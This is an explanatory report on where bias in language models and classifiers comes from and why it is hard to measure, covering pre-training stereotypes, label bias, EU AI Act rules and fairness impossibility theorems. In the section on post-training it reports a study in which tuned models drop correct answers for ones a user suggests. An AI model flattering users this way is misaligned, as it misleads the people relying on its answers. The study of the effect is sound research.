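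To check whether the stereotypes came from word co-occurrence, the researchers calculated the difference in PMI for each sentence pair, as in the librarian example. They counted two words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own pre-training text. They compared these differences with the model's leaning on each pair, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. Before training there was no correlation. From step 2,000 of pre-training (about 0.1% of the way through for OLMo 2 1B), the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both tests. The same happened in Pythia 1B. Post-training left the correlation largely intact in OLMo 2 1B.

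The bias score also rose together with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, with a correlation of 0.90 over all of pre-training. This is weaker evidence than the PMI comparison, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. The PMI comparison holds across sentence pairs within a single model, which tends to favour the stereotype more in pairs where the text does so more.

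Chance also affects how biased a model turns out to be. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million weights, that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The lowest and highest overall CrowS-Pairs scores were 3.94 percentage points apart. Scores for physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap equals 14 pairs. A developer could not solve this by picking the best seed, because the seed that scored closest to the ideal 50% on one test was not the closest on the other.

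### Changing the training data

If stereotypes come from the text, developers might remove them by choosing better text. Yahia and colleagues tested this on 25 models of about a billion weights. Each was trained on a different mixture or selection of data (a "recipe"), with the other settings fixed. The table gives some of the bias scores, each with a margin of error of a little over two points.

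| Pre-training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.29% | 60.40% |
| Falcon+CC (web text) | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by the DCLM filter | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| DCLM | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM, top 10% by the DCLM filter | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM, top 10% by the FineWeb-Edu filter | 55.40% | 60.30% |
| DCLM, top 3% by the FineWeb-Edu filter | 52.00% | 59.97% |

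Removing Reddit data hardly changed the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Quality filters also had inconsistent effects. Keeping only the 10% of documents that the DCLM filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM. Both changes could be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap and the ten Pythia models differed by as much even though their training data was the same.

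Mixing sources was no more predictable. A blend of 75% DCLM and 25% Dolma scored 63.49% on StereoSet, higher than either source alone.

These results give little support to the idea of reducing bias by dropping individual sources. The associations are spread across many kinds of text, so the model can learn much the same patterns from the sources that remain. A developer who checks only one test, or only the overall score, may also mistake a shift from one type of bias to another for an improvement.

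The last two rows of the table show more encouraging results for the FineWeb-Edu filter, which keeps educational writing from every source. The more strictly it selected, the lower the CrowS-Pairs score fell. When the filter kept only 3% of the text, the score was 7 points below that of unfiltered DCLM, a gap too large for the margins of error to explain. However, the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, and the developer would have to discard the other 97% of the text.

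Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes to pre-training. Their results suggest this would be difficult. On CrowS-Pairs, only the strictest educational filter produced a score statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and on StereoSet, none of their recipes did.

### What post-training leaves in place

A model's bias score could stay the same even if post-training replaced one cause of the bias with another. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a model contribute to its output. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token.

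The researchers ran each StereoSet sentence through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, such as "Italy" in "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", which weakened the model's bias towards the stereotype. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activations at one point in the model to their values from the first run. If the bias returns, those activations carry some of the information that produces it.

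Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B leaned towards gender stereotypes by 0.241, measured as the average difference in log-probability between the paired sentences. Adding noise reduced this to 0.145, and restoring the subject's activations in the first layer recovered 70% of the drop. The 0.145 that remained with the noise may have less to do with the subject, and some of it could reflect that the stereotyped descriptions are more common words.

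The researchers then copied activations between two versions of the same model, from before and after post-training. Activations from the other version worked about as well as the model's own, which suggests that post-training had not changed how the model represents the subject. In OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the shares of the leaning that the two sets of activations recovered at the subject in the first layer differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The strength of the leaning changed modestly, from a fall of 9% to a rise of 14%, depending on the model and the type of bias. One reason may be that post-training had barely altered these models. In OLMo 2 1B, the weights before and after had a similarity of 0.995, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

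In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pre-training were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The groups were not sharply separate, though, and the two models also differ in design, so some of the resemblance may come from design rather than pre-training text.

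### Biases that appear in post-training

The same study shows that pre-training is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning produced strong leanings that the pre-trained models did not have. Before fine-tuning, T5 had almost no tendency to be swayed by believable conclusions when judging valid arguments (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Afterwards it scored 0.50, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the T5 models still leaned towards the bias and most of the OLMo models away from it. The direction therefore seems to depend on the pre-trained model, even though it appears only after fine-tuning.

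Post-training can also change how often a group appears while leaving stereotypes in place. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B write short stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times those of the pre-trained model after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The pre-trained model needed a different prompt, which may explain some of the first increase but not the later ones. Occupational stereotypes persisted at every stage.

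Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause of the shift in the data from the first stage. That data contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. A developer who audited the data by counting words would not have predicted the shift.

The strongest evidence that post-training creates bias concerns a different kind of error, in which an irrelevant cue in the prompt pulls a model towards a wrong answer. This error is systematic, but it does not necessarily involve unfair treatment of any group. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without seven kinds of cue. These included an answer suggested by the user, a true but irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake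 earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen. The study counted a switch only if the model answered correctly without the cue and chose the cue's wrong answer with it.

| Model family | Switches before post-training | Switches after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
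| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a model can switch only on questions that it gets right without the cue, and a model that has not learned to follow instructions may get fewer questions right. Gupta and colleagues also looked only at the questions that OLMo 2 7B got right without the cue. The share it switched on rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of post-training, in which developers train the model on example answers, so the effect is still large when accuracy is taken into account.

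Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the pre-trained models already had this tendency without showing it in their answers. They gave these models the same prompts and tried to predict from the activations which questions the post-trained versions would switch answers on. Outside the Qwen family, they found only a weak signal, mostly from the cue in which the user suggests an answer. In the post-trained models, they found a clear activation pattern for each cue, and subtracting it corrected between 7% and 20% of the switched answers.

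Qwen2.5 is the exception, since it followed cues even before post-training. Its developers report that earlier, post-trained Qwen models helped filter its pre-training data and wrote some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may have passed the tendency on, but they could not test the idea. The study required single-letter answers with no reasoning beforehand. In a small pilot with reasoning, the internal patterns were much weaker and mostly different, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

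### Tracing a bias to its stage

Models learn to associate groups with traits or jobs mainly during pre-training. These associations appear early, follow the co-occurrence of words in the text, and largely survive later training. Post-training is the main source of the tendency to follow irrelevant cues in four of the five model families tested, and of the shift towards female characters in OLMo 3. Cognitive biases seem to depend on both stages. Even if a developer cleaned the pre-training text perfectly, the model could therefore still learn in post-training to agree with whatever answer the user suggests. Perfecting post-training alone would still leave the developer starting from a model that had learned the web's stereotypes.

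Researchers don't know how far this division holds for the largest models. To trace a bias to the stage of training where it arose, they need a model's checkpoints and often its training data, and the developers of leading commercial models rarely release either. Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights and did their activation patching on models with 1 to 1.5 billion, while the models in the study of cues had 7 to 9 billion. Larger models with longer post-training may change more after pre-training than these did.

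## Why the data cannot show how biased they are

Even a developer who holds all of the training data may be unable to tell how biased they are. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 people from group B. Its assessors marked 300 of them as qualified for a job and 700 as unqualified. The 700 include all 200 group B graduates of certain schools. The employer also has records on 1,000 people from group A, with 500 marked as qualified, and we will assume that the marks for group A are correct.

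Two explanations fit every entry in the records equally well. The assessors may have been right about the 200 graduates, because their courses left out something the job requires. Or the assessors may have been prejudiced and all 200 were qualified, in which case group B would have 500 qualified people, as many as group A.

Now suppose that a model learns to reproduce the records exactly.

| Measure | Calculated from the records | True value if the assessors were right | True value if they were prejudiced |
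|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in group B | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| True positive rate, group B | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy, group B | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 0 points | 40 points |

The employer sees only the first column of figures. Testing the model on records kept back from training does not help, because the same assessors wrote those too. Such a test can lead the employer to choose the worse model. If the assessors were prejudiced, a model that also accepted the 200 graduates would be perfectly accurate, but a test against the records would count those 200 acceptances as errors and put its accuracy for group B at 80%.

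Statisticians say that a quantity is not identified when different values of it would produce the same data. The employer might suspect bias if nearly all group A graduates of the same schools were marked as qualified, but they may have taken different courses. Any figure calculated from the data alone, including the measures in the Data Bias Profile, is the same under both explanations, so it cannot show which is correct.

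### One equation with two unknowns

The example is a case of a general rule. If the only errors are qualified people marked as unqualified, then

r = p × (1 − f)

where r is the recorded rate (the share of the group marked as qualified), p is the true rate, and f is the flip rate, the share of qualified people who have the wrong label. The employer knows that r is 0.30. That fits a true rate of 30% with no errors, 40% with a flip rate of 25%, 50% with a flip rate of 40%, or 60% with a flip rate of 50%. One equation cannot fix two unknowns. Ceccon and colleagues knew the flip rate in their experiment only because they had flipped the labels themselves.

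Other kinds of error add more unknowns. The assessors may also have marked some unqualified people as qualified. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers the possibility that qualified members of a group are missing from the data, perhaps because they had better options elsewhere. If half of the qualified people in group B never applied, the records contain only 300 of the 600, and the true rate is 600 out of 1,300, or 46%, even if every label is correct.

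Real datasets have the same problem. In the Compas data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants have no recorded reoffence. That difference could be real. But the figures would be the same if both groups reoffended equally often and the authorities caught every Black reoffender but missed a quarter of the white ones.

### Assumptions that would settle the question

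The employer could assume that both groups have the same base rate. Half of group A is qualified, so half of group B would be too, and the flip rate would be 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 40%. Evidence sometimes supports such an assumption. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates, although their arrest rates differ greatly. Without evidence, the assumption can create the bias it was meant to remove, because if the assessors were right, the employer would be overriding 200 correct labels. The assumption also gives only the number of errors, so the employer still would not know which 200 of the 700 people have the wrong label.

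Alternatively, the employer could take the flip rate from a study of similar assessors. If those assessors overlooked 40% of qualified people in group B, the true rate is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. But the answer is sensitive to the flip rate. A flip rate of 30% would give a true rate of 43%, and a flip rate of 50% would give 60%. The employer also has to trust that its own assessors behave like those in the study.

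The most direct solution is to get information from outside the records. The employer could give a random sample of the 700 people a trial in the job. If the assessors were prejudiced, 200 of the 700, or 29%, are qualified, and the chance that ten people picked at random would include none of them is about 3%. So ten trials would nearly settle which of the two explanations is right, though measuring the flip rate precisely would take many more.

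This works only if the new measurement is better than the old one. A second panel of assessors with the same prejudice would confirm the first panel's mistakes. For some labels, no better measurement exists. For example, nobody has a full list of undetected crimes.

Researchers have also tried to model the causal process that produced the labels and then remove the effects of its unfair parts. Bakalar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on the structure of the causal model, which nobody can usually check against evidence. They also note that fairness papers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

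### When biased labels can be corrected

Two mathematical results show that a correct model can be recovered from biased data, but both rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

Blum and Stangl start with the rule for each group that makes the fewest mistakes possible with the available features. They assume that these rules accept the same share of both groups and make mistakes equally often in both, which implies equal base rates. The data for group A are accurate. In group B, every qualified person has the same chance of being missing from the data, and each qualified person who remains has the same chance of being mislabeled.

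Ordinary training can fail abruptly on such data. Suppose the best rule would accept 900 people from group B, of whom 600 are qualified and 300 are not, and the features cannot distinguish the two any further. If two-thirds of the qualified people are missing from the data, 200 qualified and 300 unqualified people remain. Accepting them all now produces 300 errors, while rejecting them all produces 200, so a model trained only to minimise errors rejects everyone in group B.

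Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal opportunity can prevent this. A model that rejected everyone in group B would have a true positive rate of zero there, so it would also have to reject everyone in group A. Because the data for group A are accurate, those rejections would lower the model's measured accuracy. If group A is large enough, the labels are not too noisy and the data are unlimited, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best rule for the true population. So even a developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to impose a fairness requirement.

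The proof relies on the errors being random, so that the people still correctly marked as qualified are a random sample of all the qualified people. A model's true positive rate is then the same in the biased data as in reality. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which the wrong labels distort. The best rule accepts many of the qualified people mislabelled as unqualified, and those acceptances are counted as false positives, so its false positive rate looks too high in group B.

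In the school example, the errors would all fall on graduates of particular schools, so they would not be random. The model that copies the records has a measured true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity even if it misses 40% of the qualified people in group B.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make a different assumption. They suppose that the people who assigned the labels were trying to be accurate, so that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They also assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness standard that the developer chooses. If the standard is demographic parity, their result takes a simple form for members of the disadvantaged group:

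true odds = k × recorded odds

The odds are the chance that a person is qualified divided by the chance that they are not, and k is the same for everyone in the group. If k is 4, a recorded chance of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 50% (1 to 1), and a recorded chance of 50% becomes 80%. The developer finds k by repeatedly retraining the model, adjusting how much each example counts (reweighting), until the model meets the standard.

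The chosen standard therefore determines the size of the correction. Demographic parity for the true labels means that base rates are equal across groups, so the method would "correct" a real difference between groups just as it would a false one. It would also fail in the school example if the assessors were prejudiced, because the recorded chance that one of those graduates is qualified is zero, and zero multiplied by any k is still zero. Jiang and Nachum write that the relationship between true and biased labels is generally unknown, and that learning the true labels is difficult without further assumptions.

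### Two worldviews

Since the data do not settle the question, people rely on prior beliefs about the groups or the records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) names two such beliefs, using a distinction between the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) and what the records capture (the observed space). The first belief, "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect the real qualities with little distortion. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the construct space, so any large difference between them in the records comes from how the records were made.

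Friedler and colleagues found that earlier work on fairness generally adopted one worldview or the other. Even the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions depends on this choice. It refers to similarity in people's real qualities, which a developer can measure only by assuming that the records are accurate or by knowing how they are distorted. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) explain in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* that such assumptions are necessary because the true quantity typically cannot be measured. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that both worldviews cannot be true of the same records if the recorded outcomes differ between groups.

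Each worldview suits some records. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a hospital that assumed equal rates would serve both badly. A real difference can still be unjust, as when fewer graduates from group B know chemistry because their schools have no laboratories. But where independent evidence shows that two groups commit a crime equally often, "we're all equal" is the better assumption about their arrest records.

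The truth can also lie between the two worldviews. If 100 of the 200 graduates in the example were qualified, the true rate would be 40%. When the evidence cannot settle which worldview is right, the choice between them determines who bears the risk of a mistake. An employer turns away 200 qualified people if it wrongly trusts its records, and may hire 200 people who cannot do the job if it wrongly assumes equality.

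### Scores measured against corrupted labels

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading biased labels can be by corrupting labels known to be good. In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour, and the label is an annotator's outline of that object. A common score is the overlap between the model's outline and the label, as a percentage of the total area the two cover.

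The researchers took 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, as a careless annotator might, but left the men's outlines alone. They then trained models on the altered data and measured the gap between men's and women's scores against both the altered labels and the originals.

| Share of women's outlines altered | Gap measured against altered labels | True gap |
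|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

A developer with only the altered labels would have seen the gap narrow slightly while the true gap tripled. The measured gap was about twice the true one at first and then well below it, so always adjusting the figure in the same direction would not have corrected it. This is probably because the model still drew mostly full outlines for women at 50%, which were scored as mistakes against the altered labels. At 75% it had learned to draw outlines that were too small, which matched most of the labels.

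Parikh and colleagues also tried to find the bad labels without using the originals. They trained models on part of the data, applied them to the rest, and flagged every pixel where a model confidently predicted a different label. When no outlines were altered, the rate of suspected errors was about 3% for both sexes. It stayed near 3% for men, but for women it rose to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were altered and to 15.0% when half were. The method also showed that the women's outlines were too small.

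This is consistent with the identification argument, because the method assumes that the models have learned the correct pattern from the good labels and that this pattern applies to the bad ones. When the researchers altered every woman's outline, the models learned to treat the small outlines as normal, so the warning signs weakened.

The method's results were less clear on photographs of skin lesions. Before the researchers altered anything, it flagged 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. The annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues therefore describe their measures as indicators of possible label bias, not estimates of the true error.

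Their method for correcting the bias also needs outside knowledge, because someone must specify a group whose labels are more reliable. The method learns a separate drawing style for each group, then applies the specified group's style to everyone. When half of the women's outlines were altered, specifying the men reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. If every group's labels are bad, the method may reproduce the errors.

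### Small groups

Even when every label is correct, a developer may have data on too few people to measure a gap between groups. In the hiring example at the start, the true positive rates of 84% and 70% came from only 50 capable people in group A and 40 in group B. If the model were equally good at finding capable people in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 14 points more than one time in ten.

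Smaller gaps require much more data. Suppose the true positive rate is really 0.80 in one group and 0.75 in the other. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 80%), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The number of positive cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

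where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that false-alarm rate and that power. Only people who truly have the outcome count towards n. If 40% of each group is qualified, the developer needs correct labels for about 2,700 people per group. If the outcome is a disease that affects 5% of people, the figure is about 21,800.

Combining attributes soon leaves too few people to measure gaps reliably. Suppose a company has records on 100,000 applicants, a tenth of them from an ethnic minority. If half of that minority are women, and a fifth of those women are over 55, that leaves 1,000 older women from the minority, of whom about 400 are qualified. If the company compares them with 400 qualified people from another group whose rate is 0.80, it can reliably detect a gap only if their rate is at least about 8 percentage points lower. If one in ten of these women has a disability, 40 qualified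 disabled women remain, and the smallest gap the company can reliably detect is about 28 points.

Unlike the identification problem, this problem shrinks as the company collects more data of the same kind. But for some very small groups, collecting enough data may take years. Until then, a test that finds no significant gap is weak evidence that there is none.

### Access to protected attributes

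To compare true positive rates between groups, a developer has to know who belongs to which group. Organisations often do not collect protected attributes, because the law restricts it, customers object, or they believe that not knowing a person's race prevents discrimination. Yet the health-care algorithm was biased even though it did not use race, and researchers could find the bias only because they had a record of each patient's race. A developer could guess the attribute from names or addresses, but wrong guesses can distort the measured gap between groups.

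European law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data. An annotated edition of a new provision in the EU's AI Act, *Article 4a*, lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The current text, published by the European Commission as *Article 10*, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems or have them developed) to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers therefore do not have to prove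 that no bias remains, which would often be impossible. They must also address their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. For the employer in the example, that would mean stating that it treats its assessors' marks as a measure of who is qualified.

The original Article 10 also allowed providers to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with the broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must secure the data, limit who can see them, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They may not give other parties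 access, which could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

The permission already applies, but the duties in Article 10 do not yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

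One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

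## Why no model is unbiased by every standard

Every learner needs inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others. For example, suppose an employer knows three yes/no facts about each applicant: whether they have a degree, relevant experience and a reference. That makes eight possible combinations. The employer has seen how people with six of them performed, but it has never hired an experienced graduate without a reference, or anyone with only a reference.

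Four rules fit everything the employer has seen. They agree on the six familiar combinations and differ only on the two new kinds of applicant. One rule accepts both kinds, one rejects both, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. A learner that treated all four rules alike could not decide about either kind, because two rules accept it and two reject it. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 combinations, and a learner that has seen 1,000 of them still has almost 17 million rules that fit.

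In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell argued that a learner needs some basis besides its training examples for choosing among the rules that fit them, such as a preference for simple rules. Otherwise it can only guess about new cases.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learners have the same average accuracy on new cases if every possible rule is equally likely. Whatever a learner predicts for the two new kinds of applicant, it is right about both under one of the four rules, about one under two of them, and about neither under the fourth, so its average accuracy is 50%. In practice the rules are not equally likely. Experience usually helps whether or not an applicant has a reference, so a learner that expects such regularities does better than chance.

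Learning requires a preference for some rules over others, but that preference need not be unfair. If one of the three facts were the applicant's sex instead of a reference, the learner would still have to favour some rules, but it could favour ones that ignore sex.

### The arithmetic behind conflicting measures

Fairness measures conflict for a reason that has nothing to do with how a model learns. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties together four of the measures in the hiring example:

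FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of capable people the model misses, so 1 − FNR is the true positive rate.

The equation follows from counting. Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the model has a true positive rate and a precision of 0.8 in both.

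| Count | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 50 | 20 |
| Capable people selected | 40 | 16 |
| All people selected | 50 | 20 |
| People selected who are not capable | 10 | 4 |
| All people who are not capable | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In group A, the model selects 40 of the 50 capable people. Since 80% of its selections are right, it selects 50 people, 10 of whom are not capable. The group has 50 people who are not capable, so the false positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 0.20. In group B, the same steps give 4 wrong selections among the 80 people who are not capable, a rate of 0.05. An applicant who cannot do the job is therefore four times as likely to be selected in group A as in group B, and the developer cannot change that without changing the precision or the true positive rate in at least one group.

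The developer can make any two of the three measures equal across the groups by letting the third differ. In the table, the model has equal precision and equal opportunity, but its false positive rates differ. To bring both false positive rates to 0.05 while keeping precision at 0.8, the model would have to select only 10 of the 50 capable people in group A, a true positive rate of 0.2. To give group B the same true and false positive rates as group A, it would have to select 16 capable people and 16 others from group B, and its precision in that group would fall to 0.5.

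All three measures can match if the base rates are equal, because the equation then gives the same answer for both groups. They can also match if the model selects only capable people, because both false positive rates are then zero.

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, worked out which combinations of six common fairness measures a model can satisfy at once. They found 12 combinations, seven pairs and five sets of three, to which no other measure can be added. A developer can therefore satisfy at most three of the six together.

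### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova was responding to a public argument about COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were nearly twice as likely to have a low-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was equally precise for both groups, meaning that about the same share of the Black and white defendants it labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Other researchers showed that the scores were also calibrated.

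Both sides had their facts right. In the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova reanalysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The first factor in the equation, p / (1 − p), is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with equal precision and equal true positive rates, a Black defendant who did not reoffend would have been 1.6 times as likely to get a high-risk label as a white defendant who did not reoffend. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS also gave a high-risk label to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

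ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as "high risk", a cutoff that some critics argued was too low. Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants at a cutoff of 7. If the courts had kept precision equal and cut the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the tool would have failed to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ between the groups, since even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

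The choice of measure affects how long people spend in prison. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 0.20 in one group and 0.05 in another, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.8 months longer in the first group than in the second. Chouldechova also warns that the recorded base rates may be wrong, because the police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

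### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes/no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

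The proof is short for a score that estimates a probability. Write x for the average score of people who have the outcome and y for the average score of people who do not, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so in each group

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The one way out is x = 1 and y = 0, where the first equation holds for any base rate. That is perfect prediction.

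The model in the hiring example shows the conflict. The base rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B. People who did well had an average score of 0.62 in group A and 0.55 in group B. People who did badly averaged 0.38 and 0.30. On average, group B receives lower scores than group A for the same performance, even though the scores are calibrated.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that when groups have equal base rates, giving everyone that rate as their score always meets the three conditions. But such a score is useless for choosing between people, and whether a better one exists depends on the data.

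The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a panel of judges faces the same conflict as an algorithm. It holds even when the true probability for every combination of features is known, so neither better training nor more accurate records can remove the conflict.

### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of standards can certify that a model is fair, as the paper defines it. Since no model can satisfy every standard, a developer might test only for the most important ones, but passing those tests would not establish that the model is fair in this sense.

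Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the share of each group that the model selects, which is the average of a number that is 1 for people selected and 0 for everyone else. But groups with the same average can still differ. Suppose everyone in group A is 40 years old, while half of group B is 30 and half is 50. Both groups have an average age of 40, but half of group B is under 35 and nobody in group A is. Comparing the share of people under 35 as well would reveal this difference, but other groups could match on both measures and still differ in some other way.

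Matsui Smola and Smola show that no finite list of criteria can rule out every difference between groups. They represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups pass it if the arrow is at right angles to it. A finite list covers only finitely many dimensions, so an arrow can be at right angles to every direction on the list and still have some length. The groups will then fail a new criterion that points along the arrow.

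The proof assumes that the groups' data differ in some way and that the space is rich enough to register any difference. It does not assume unequal base rates, as the results on COMPAS do.

But its definition of fairness is very demanding. To pass every criterion, the two groups would need identical data. The failed criterion may concern a harmless difference and need not involve the model's decisions. For example, a model that rejected everyone would treat both groups alike, but it would still fail some criterion if the groups differed in age. A firm that has decided which ten comparisons matter can check all ten, and Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite list is enough when the relevant criteria are all combinations of a limited set. The theorem does rule out the common inference that a model that passes a list of tests has no other disparities.

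The undetected difference can also shrink quickly as more criteria are applied. In an experiment on the COMPAS data, the difference left after applying the two most informative criteria was too small to measure. But those criteria were constructed statistically to capture as much variation in the data as possible, and they are not the measures that courts or regulators use.

The same paper strengthens the older results by showing that, when base rates differ between two groups, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of three standards: the scores have the same distribution in both groups, they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, or people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups.

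### Features without group information

Since these conflicts come from the groups' data, a developer might transform the features so that they no longer reveal who belongs to which group. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the base rates differ, and the transformed features have the same distribution in each group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, then the features contain no information about the outcome.

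The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a yes/no decision. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the proportion of capable people is 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in another, and a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both. The gap in selection rates is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If both groups must have the same true and false positive rates, the gap closes only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, and the model then selects capable people no more often than anyone else.

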